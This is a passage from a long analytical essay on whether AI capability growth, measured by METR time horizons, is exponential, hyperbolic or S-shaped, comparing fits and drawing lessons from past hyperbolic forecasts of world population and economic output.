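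Another user, gjm, looked at the code and found that the comparison was unfair. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbolas by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. He then scored both curves on squared errors in the horizon itself, which give much more weight to long horizons. For example, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while overestimating a 30-second horizon by a factor of ten is an error of four and a half minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts nine times as much as the other, though on a logarithmic scale it counts far less. The exponential did well when scored on the logarithm of the horizon and badly when scored on the horizon itself.

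When gjm fitted both curves in the same way, the exponential fit better. Its total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. (Elsewhere gjm gave 0.209 for that hyperbola, which is also worse than the exponential.) With logarithms for both, the hyperbola did much worse still. Valentin2026 agreed and corrected his post.

In the original results, the fit kept improving up to q = 40. This suggests that the data are close to exponential, because the hyperbola approaches an exponential as q and T grow together, and at q = 40 the exponent ε is only 0.025. METR's March 2025 paper had already found that an exponential fitted the models released since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The first three dates in the table have now passed, and METR's horizons are still finite.

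The exponential's better fit didn't establish how growth would continue. gjm also tried a double exponential, which fitted almost equally well and grows much faster later on. An S-curve had a lower error but used an extra parameter, and it grows much more slowly.

### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

*AI 2027* originally gave equal weight to two possibilities. The time horizon could keep doubling at a constant pace, or each doubling could take less time than the one before, as on a hyperbola.

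The superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against this fit, and doubted that any model with eight times that horizon would appear by the end of the year. No such model appeared, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured 50% horizon at the end of 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. The line was therefore too high by a factor of about nine in December. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the line reached that level only a few months early.

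Leaving aside feedback from AI speeding up AI research, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons more than about 5% weight. He doubted the forecasters' main argument for superexponential growth without that feedback, which was that people have "meta-skills" that let them handle projects of any length, so an AI that acquired them would find each doubling of its horizon easier than the last.

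One of the forecasters mostly agreed with Hilton about the data, and said the data hardly distinguished the two hypotheses. This forecaster argued for acceleration on conceptual grounds, finding it very implausible that each further doubling would take as much additional computation as the last. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it means METR's chart shouldn't be cited as evidence for the superexponential assumption.

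A second conceptual argument is that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. However, METR defines the horizon by how often an AI succeeds, not by whether it succeeds more often than people do. If everyone's success rate falls as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon.

### A horizon relative to people

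The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) removes this difficulty by defining an AI's human-relative horizon as the task length at which its success-rate curve crosses that of METR's paid professionals. Below that length, the AI is more reliable. The professionals also failed more often at longer tasks, and their curve passes 50% at 98 minutes and falls to 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

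By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbola also fitted much better than an exponential, receiving 99% of the weight in a standard statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters. For METR's own measure, the same comparison slightly favoured the exponential, by 55% to 45%. According to the post, these weights, which exclude the two oldest models, change a lot depending on which early models are included.

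There is a simple reason for a blow-up here. Write h and b for the AI's curve and h′ and b′ for the human one. The curves cross where

ln d = (b ln h − b′ ln h′)/(b − b′)

The AI's success has so far fallen more steeply with task length than human success has, so b is larger than b′. If b falls to b′, the denominator becomes zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. This only requires the AI's success to start higher than human success and decline at the same rate. METR's 50% horizon, by contrast, could become infinite only if task length no longer affected the AI's success.

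Claude Opus 4.5 came very close to this point. Its odds of success fell by 33% with each doubling of task length, compared with 32% for the professionals and 44% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days earlier. The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's own figure for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes.

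The 840,000-year figure comes from dividing by a number close to zero, so a small error in either curve changes it enormously. METR has also said that it gave its professionals too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon drops to 36 minutes, putting it slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes instead of above it.

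For a given 50% horizon, a model with a flatter curve succeeds more often on long tasks but fails more often on short ones, so a flatter curve is not always a sign of progress. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

The post's hyperbola blows up on 2 September 2026 with METR's human data, on 28 December if people could do half of the 16-hour tasks, and on 16 April 2027 if they could do 80% of them. Extending the trend in the curves' steepness instead gives about 2029. On the measured human data, Opus 4.5 had practically reached the blow-up point months before the first date. The blow-up only meant that an AI had become more reliable than a group of weakly motivated contractors, so nothing resembling infinite capability followed.

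### The S-curve that later models left behind

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by this fit the slowdown had already begun.

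An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The leading time horizons in mid-2025, the curve's steepest point, were between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. In December, METR had published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but that model was not among the 15 in the fit, so the curve was probably out of date when the paper appeared.

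Their second model, which has more theory behind it, multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. The curves are steepest in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can look like steady rapid growth until the last one flattens. On this view, an exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop. The model stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

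Ge and colleagues repeated the comparison that misled Valentin2026. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a forecast of their own.

Within weeks METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves that people predicted too early, ahead of solar power forecasts that expected a levelling-off year after year. METR's estimate was also well above its own exponential trend, in which a horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, reaches about three hours in February 2026.

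Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands well. Under this rule, a trend lasts on average about as long again as it has lasted so far. If AI's rapid growth began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. If the faster growth since the start of 2024 counts as a separate trend, it has lasted less than three years, and the chance rises to about 40%.

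### The record up to November 2026

For a few months in early 2026, METR's time horizon estimates looked hyperbolic. The horizon rose from 2.3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 in November and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. The first increase implies a doubling time of 3.3 months, and the second implies 1.9 months. A hyperbola through all three points becomes infinite in the spring of 2026.

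Cotra (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had guessed the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. That estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark had too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

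METR (2026) announced in January that a new version of its benchmark had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new version, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, to 4.3 months. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added new, much longer tasks. METR now estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's January guess of 24 hours for the end of the year, although her guess was about the older tasks. She would have done worse if she had switched in March to a hyperbola through the latest three models.

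METR's successive doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months show that growth is faster than it was before 2024. It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. The drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months coincided with a change of tasks, and the change of tasks in January had alone shortened the estimate by about 20%. The time horizons of 16 hours measured in spring and 27 hours in November also come from different tasks, so comparing them would not give a reliable doubling time.

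Progress on METR's tasks may also differ from progress in the research ability that the growth models describe. Naam found a gap at OpenAI between performance on benchmarks and on internal research tasks. A similar gap exists at Google, where the 80% horizon on internal tasks was about nine minutes, 41 times shorter than benchmarks implied. If such gaps keep widening, the growth rate of the benchmark horizon could rise while AI's contribution to real research grew at a steady rate.

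### Three curves through the same data

If the faster growth since 2024 is real, it could have come about in at least three ways. A new training method could have raised the growth rate once, giving one exponential followed by a steeper one. The rate could have risen gradually to a new value and then stopped rising. Or it could be rising without end, as in hyperbolic growth.

The following table uses assumed numbers that roughly match METR's record. In the second column, the horizon doubles every seven months until March 2024 and every four months afterwards. In the third, the doubling time falls from seven months to four gradually, with most of the change spread over about two years. The fourth is a hyperbola with ε = 0.095, fitted to the second column up to November 2026.

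| Date | Two exponentials | Smooth bend | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 3.9 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| March 2022 | 42 seconds | 42 seconds | 37 seconds |
| March 2024 | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| March 2025 | 60 minutes | 63 minutes | 54 minutes |
| March 2026 | 8.0 hours | 8.1 hours | 6.9 hours |
| November 2026 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 35 hours |
| March 2028 | 510 hours | 510 hours | 2,500 hours |
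| March 2030 | 33,000 hours | 33,000 hours | 5 billion hours |
| November 2030 | 130,000 hours | 130,000 hours | infinite |

The curves differ from one another by at most a factor of 1.4 up to November 2026, while the horizon grows nearly 30,000-fold. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. The data constrain the blow-up date just as weakly, since hyperbolas that reach infinity in March 2029 and in March 2034 both stay within a factor of 1.6 of the two exponentials over the same period.

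Choosing between the curves therefore requires evidence about causes. Reasoning training is an obvious candidate for a one-off change, since companies scaled it up quickly from a small base and cannot keep raising its share of their computing power forever. METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests feedback. Both explanations could be true. New training methods may have caused the shift from the first exponential to the second, and AI assistance may now be starting to bend the second upward.

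More complicated curves need even more data. Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* proposes a model of financial bubbles from the same family as the one that Jin and colleagues fitted to counts of AI systems. In it, growth speeds up towards a critical date through surges and pauses that come closer together. Runchey likes the model because one can reject it before the critical date if the pauses don't appear or the fitted exponent falls outside a set range. But it has seven parameters, and Runchey concludes that METR's series is too short to estimate them.

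### What an infinite horizon would mean

Even a perfect fit to a hyperbola would not establish what becomes infinite. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no natural scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, so the shape of a growth curve depends on the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and those odds have improved exponentially.

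The exponent of a hyperbola also depends on which measure is used. If A follows a hyperbola with excess exponent ε, then A^s follows one with excess exponent ε/s. For example, if a time horizon grew as the fourth power of software efficiency, an ε of 0.39 for efficiency would correspond to about 0.1 for the horizon. A forecaster therefore can't use an exponent from METR's chart in the research equation without knowing how the two measures are related.

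The blow-up date depends less on the choice of measure. Raising A to a positive power or taking its logarithm leaves the date unchanged, because the new measure goes to infinity exactly when A does. Ord calls such measures similar. But a measure with no upper limit can also correspond to one that has a limit, and then an infinity in the first is a finite value in the second. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. The early equations for black holes contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and that nothing physical becomes infinite there.

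Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability that goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes. He considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar.

Such a measure can easily produce a hyperbola. Suppose an AI fails at a constant rate of F times per hour of human-equivalent work. Its chance of completing a task of d hours is e^(−Fd), and its 50% horizon is (ln 2)/F. If F falls linearly by 0.1 a year, reaching zero at date T, the horizon is proportional to 1/(T − t), which is a hyperbola with ε = 1.

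| Time before T | Failures per hour | Success on a one-hour task | 50% horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 61% | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 90% | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 0.008 | 99.2% | 83 |
| 1 day | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 2,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The AI improves at a steady pace, with no feedback. On the last day, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by 0.03 percentage points while its horizon goes from 2,500 hours to infinity. If the failure rate fell by a constant percentage each year instead, the horizon would grow exponentially and never reach infinity. In practice some failures would probably remain, as they do in most systems, but physics does not rule out perfect reliability on a limited set of tasks as it rules out infinite computing power.

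An AI with an infinite METR horizon would complete the kinds of task in the benchmark without fail, whatever their length. It might still learn slowly, need far more examples than a person, or lack originality, because the benchmark tests none of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

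Ord adds that a horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can manage, not how fast it works. Under his theorem, capability can blow up only if the time needed to build the next AI gets close to zero, and perfect reliability on long tasks would not be enough to bring that about.

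## How earlier hyperbolic forecasts turned out

Fits to AI data are only a few years old, so most of their predictions are still untested. But researchers have been fitting hyperbolas to world population and world output since 1960, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The 1960 population forecast

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They argued that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population may grow at a higher percentage rate. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

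N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula is the hyperbola from the first section, with ε = 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The typical error was 7%, and they gave the blow-up date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The physicist Victor Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

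| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1925 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for a long time. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), it beat conventional demographic forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Umpleby's bibliography lists his 1987 follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the formula predicted 8.3 billion people for 2004, 22 years too early.

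Actual population growth fell below this curve's growth rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. The curve's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). It was about 1.8% in 1980 and 1.3% in 2000. This twenty-year lag may explain why TechSpot says the forecast worked until the late 1970s, while the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000.

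### Why population growth sped up and then slowed down

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, and as long as incomes stay near subsistence, population rises in step with technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, so population follows a hyperbola with ε = 1. Using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, Kremer estimated ε at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

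The second assumption then stopped being true. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. TechSpot reports that adding data up to 2023 weakens Kremer's link between population size and growth. The new observations cover a tiny part of the million years, but they include the largest populations, which affect the estimate most.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) identifies a mathematical weakness in the hyperbola, which it derives by replacing a feedback factor e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, where y is population and K is the strength of the feedback. This approximation is accurate only while Ky is small, and is already 26% too low at Ky = 1. But the original factor makes growth even faster, so using it would not have corrected the forecast, and the change in family size has to explain the slowdown.

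### Kapitza's smooth peak

The physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the hyperbola for the past but removed the infinity. He proposed that population grows at the speed

dN/dt = C/((T₁ − t)² + τ²)

Without τ², this gives the hyperbola N = C/(T₁ − t), which is infinite at T₁. With τ², the speed reaches a finite peak at T₁ and then declines. Population follows

N = (C/τ) × arccot((T₁ − t)/τ)

where arccot is the inverse cotangent, and levels off at πC/τ. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* gives his constants as C = 1.86 × 10¹¹, T₁ = 2007 and τ = 42 years, which put the ceiling at 14 billion people. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, describes τ as the lifespan of a generation.

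The table uses these values of C and T₁ for both curves, so τ is the only difference between them.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Kapitza's curve (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 0.606 | 0.602 | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 0.899 | 0.887 | 1.3% |
| 1900 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 5% |
| 1950 | 3.26 | 2.81 | 14% |
| 2000 | 26.6 | 6.2 | 77% |
| 2007 | infinite | 7.0 | – |

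Far from T₁, the difference is about τ²/3 divided by the square of the time left. It reaches 7%, the typical error of the 1960 fit, only in 1921, when 86 years remain, or about twice τ. So data from the preceding nineteen centuries could not have shown whether the curve would go to infinity or level off.

Kapitza's constants give 8.9 billion people for November 2026, which is only 7% too high. Yakovenko still rejects the curve, because its speed should peak at the date to which the hyperbola points, and he puts that date at 2030. Growth in the number of people added each year had already peaked by about 2000, and Kapitza later moved T₁ to that year. Yakovenko smooths the population itself instead:

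N = C/√((T₁ − t)² + τ²)

In Yakovenko's model, with T₁ = 2030 and τ = 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Kapitza's curve gives 11.0 billion for 2062, although both curves approach a hyperbola in the distant past. Yakovenko's peak already looks slightly too low, since about 8.3 billion people are alive now, but he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations (UN). The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

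The hyperbola's predicted date was also less certain than the 5.5-year margin suggested. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. Yakovenko notes that when they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 instead of 0.99. A small change in the exponent can therefore offset a shift of decades in the date.

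### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, interprets the blow-up date much as Kapitza did, as the point after which change slows down. He studied two lists of major transitions, one starting with the formation of our galaxy and the other with the origin of life. For the first, he fitted

transitions per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

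This gives about one transition per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. The curve explained 99.9% of the variation. The second list, which a different researcher compiled independently, gave a date of 2027, close to von Foerster's.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each event on a list is about half as far from 2029 as the previous one, the formula follows automatically, with a constant close to 2. People remember recent history in more detail, so they may compile lists like this whatever the true pace of change. The lists can't show that growth will slow after 2029, because they contain no later events. Population growth did slow, but several decades before 2027.

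### A smooth entry that ended in a break

Population history also offers a test of smooth transitions into hyperbolic growth. For the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700, Yakovenko fits

dN/dt = (N/2,800) × (1 + N/N₀)

with time in years and N₀ = 0.39 billion people. This is the same equation as the additive handover (m = 1) in the worked comparison of human and AI research, with population in place of AI capability. Growth starts out exponential and bends gradually into a hyperbola, which becomes infinite in the year 3130.

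The curve fits more than 11,000 years of population estimates, but around 1693 growth switched to a faster curve with a blow-up date of 2030, 1,100 years earlier than the first curve's. Population was soon growing about four times as fast as before. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but this assumed a single hyperbola for the whole period. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the hyperbola works best for one era, the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that growth has followed a different pattern over the last six decades.

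### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the history of world output without any hyperbola. In his model, the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then moves to a much faster exponential. He combined an old economy of size x with a new one of size y as

(x^m + y^m)^(1/m)

The worked comparison used the same function for research speed, and here too a larger m (which Hanson writes as a) makes the transition sharper.

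With three modes, Hanson found m = 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He suggested that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. With his estimates, the sharp transition to farming, measured as the time for farming's weight in the growth rate to rise from 10% to 90%, takes about 2,400 years, or less than three of farming's doubling times. The smooth transition to industry takes only about 430 years by the same measure, but that is 68 of industry's doubling times.

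The data did not establish that the transition to industry was so smooth, because a gradual transition and an additional sharper one can look almost identical in historical data. A sum of four exponentials, with an extra mode between farming and industry, had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode model. The two models have the same number of free parameters, and Hanson wrote in the abstract of his December 2000 revision that either fits well. The best-fitting hyperbola, which blows up in 2004, had a much larger average error of 10%.

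Growth since 2000 provides another rough test. The three-mode model implies average growth of 5.2% a year from 2000 to 2019, as growth accelerates towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. The four-exponential model implies 4.5%. World output doubled in those 19 years, growing by 3.6% a year, or about 4.3% with the allowance for better goods that Hanson's data include. This slightly favours the four-exponential model.

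Hanson also used the pattern to forecast the next mode. If it speeds up growth as much as earlier transitions did, its doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the three-mode model and 18 days to four years in the four-exponential model. The four-exponential model puts the start of the new mode in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode the forecast is modeled on. So few past transitions can suggest that another is possible, but they provide little evidence about when it would start.

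### Roodman's random hyperbola

World output may follow a hyperbola with a lower exponent than population does. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from the year 1 to 1973, output per person above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to population. The total surplus therefore rose with the square of population, so an ε of 1 for population implies an ε of 0.5 for the surplus.

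Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated 0.55 by a different method. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that an early plague or invention could change everything that followed. In simplified form,

growth rate of output = sY^ε + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for depreciation. He fitted this to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median blow-up date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting the data a million years ago gave 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent observations he included.

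Roodman's fitted model put the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. That figure assumes the equation is right, and his own tests cast doubt on this. When he predicted each observation from earlier data only, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high, and output since 1990 was surprisingly low.

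The model fits recent decades poorly. With ε = 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, the remaining-time rule implies that output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year, well above the 3.6% average since 2000. The predicted date of the explosion also moved later, from a median of 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019. Over those 19 years, the predicted time left fell only from 31 years to 28.

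Roodman does not conclude that steady growth will last. He points out that standard growth models produce constant growth only if the modeler assumes it, while acceleration follows naturally if output can increase every input. The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* replies that recent growth is unsurprising if ideas get harder to find. In that case, steady growth requires a steadily growing population, and acceleration requires extra output to produce extra people. The link between output and population had weakened by the time growth fell short of Roodman's model.

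### What carries over to AI

The reason population growth slowed does not apply directly to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth accelerated for as long as higher output increased the number of workers, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. AI could restore this link, as noted in the discussion of Christiano's argument. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, likewise thinks that AI might bring back the singularity that slower population growth prevented. If so, the failure of the 1960 forecast is little evidence against an AI explosion.

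The failure of von Foerster's population forecast is much stronger evidence against trusting a date from a good fit. His group could not have learned from its 24 population estimates that families would soon choose to have fewer children. Similarly, a curve fitted to AI progress would not reveal a coming shortage of chips, a fall in investment or a new law. Forecasters could notice such a change earlier by watching the growth rate rather than the level, although the growth rate is harder to measure.

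If AI capability followed Kapitza's equation with τ = 6 months, it would stay within 7% of a pure hyperbola until about a year before the hyperbola's blow-up date. Measurements of AI are much less precise than that, so observers might notice the limit on growth even later.

AI forecasters also have less evidence of feedback than the population forecasters had. For centuries before 1960, the population had grown faster as it got larger, whereas humans did most of the research during the years covered by AI data. Yet the 1960 formula stayed roughly accurate for only about half of the time left to its blow-up date, during which the population doubled once. An AI hyperbola that stayed accurate for the same fraction of its remaining time would cover one doubling if ε = 1 and nearly a sixfold increase if ε = 0.39.

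## Whether the remaining time can be forecast

On a hyperbola, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(ε × current growth rate). A 10% error in the growth rate changes the time left by about 10%. Errors in the exponent matter more, because ε is the small difference between two larger numbers, λ and β. The central values used earlier, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give ε = 0.39. If each number is uncertain by 10%, ε could be anything from 0.15 to 0.63. At a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the blow-up is then between 10 and 44 months away.

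The closer ε is to zero, the more a small error matters. The table keeps the growth rate at its 4.5-month value and assumes that AI does all the research and that ε never changes.

| ε | Years to blow-up | Years until A has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 3.6 |
| 0 | never | 3.7 |
| −0.10 | never | 5.4 |

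Lowering ε from 0.10 to 0.05 delays the blow-up by more than five years, but the thousandfold rise by less than six months. A forecaster who knows only that ε is close to zero can say roughly when A will have grown a thousandfold, but not whether a blow-up will come in five years, in fifty years or never. Separately, nobody knows whether a thousandfold rise would be enough for transformative AI.

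### Random shocks to a hyperbola

Even with ε known exactly, progress is irregular. Kendiukhov added noise to the stage of the model in which AI does the research:

dA = kA² dt + σA² dW

Here dW is a random shock, as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets its size. With k and σ both at 0.05, A grows by about 5% per period when A = 1, give or take 5 percentage points. When A = 10, it grows by about 50%, give or take 50 percentage points.

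Without noise, the simulated explosion came after 25 periods. With noise, it came after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third, and some runs had not exploded when the simulation ended at period 200. With weaker feedback and larger shocks (k = 0.01 and σ = 0.1), an explosion might not come in any reasonable time.

The spread of these dates depends partly on how the simulation works. Starting from A = 1, the equation without noise blows up after 20 periods, and 25 is roughly what a calculation in steps of one whole period gives. With noise the difference is larger. Let u = 1/A, so that a blow-up means u reaching zero. The standard rules for random processes then give

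du = (σ²/u − k) dt − σ dW

The term −k pulls u towards zero, while σ²/u pushes it away, more strongly the closer u gets. This push is just strong enough that u never reaches zero. Taken literally, the noisy equation therefore never blows up, and the simulated explosions come from the size of the time steps. The simulation illustrates that shocks can ruin a forecast, but we can learn little about AI from its range of 25 to 200 periods.

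Kendiukhov also found that strong noise makes hyperbolic growth look exponential. An apparently exponential trend in AI could therefore mean that humans still do the research, that AI does it but its returns rise only logarithmically, or that growth is hyperbolic but very noisy. Unusually large fluctuations would be evidence of noisy hyperbolic growth. In 2020, Kendiukhov thought the first explanation was the most likely.

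The same paper's claim that nobody could mistake exponential growth for hyperbolic growth is too strong. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies apart from Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual pace in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share was rising. The sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always curves upward on a logarithmic chart, as hyperbolic growth does, but it never reaches infinity in finite time.

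### A date with a distribution

Li and colleagues also treat progress as random, but in their model A can only rise. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, 1 + h. The wait for the next improvement is random, with an average length proportional to A^(−ε), so waits tend to get shorter as A grows. As with radioactive decay, the expected further wait doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited.

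If each improvement doubles A and ε is 0.39, the average waits are the doubling times from the 17-month calculation, starting at 4.5 months. They add up to an average of 19.0 months until the blow-up. The actual time has a 5% chance of being under 9.7 months and a 5% chance of being over 31.9. The first wait alone contributes 42% of the variance because later waits are shorter.

The next table changes the size of the improvements but keeps the initial growth rate the same.

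| Size of each improvement | Average months to blow-up | 5% to 95% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of many small steps, good and bad luck average out and the date of the blow-up is quite predictable. If it consists of a few big steps, the blow-up comes later on average but is also much more likely to come within a year.

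Nobody has measured h for AI research, and Li and colleagues concede that it has no direct counterpart in the data. Companies make small improvements all the time, but they also make some large ones, such as the one Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview. This mixture makes the date harder to predict, because for a given average date and current pace, the date is most predictable when all improvements are equally large. Li and colleagues solve one example exactly in which sizes vary widely. With the same 19-month average as for doublings, the standard deviation is about nine months instead of seven.

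In this model, randomness affects the timing of the blow-up but not whether it happens. A blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements. This result depends on there being no setbacks or limits, and on improvements helping with research immediately. As the delay theorem showed, a fixed deployment time would prevent the blow-up.

### Why the forecast stays vague

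As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the average time left. After each doubling, the rest of the process is an exact copy of the whole, running 1.31 times as fast. The average time left is therefore always 4.2 times the current expected wait for a doubling, and the 5% to 95% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait.

After five doublings, for example, the expected wait is 1.2 months, and the blow-up is 4.9 months away on average, with a range of 2.5 to 8.3 months. The width of the range has fallen from 22 months to about 6, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end. Even someone who knows ε, h and the current pace exactly faces this uncertainty, because it comes from waits that have not happened yet.

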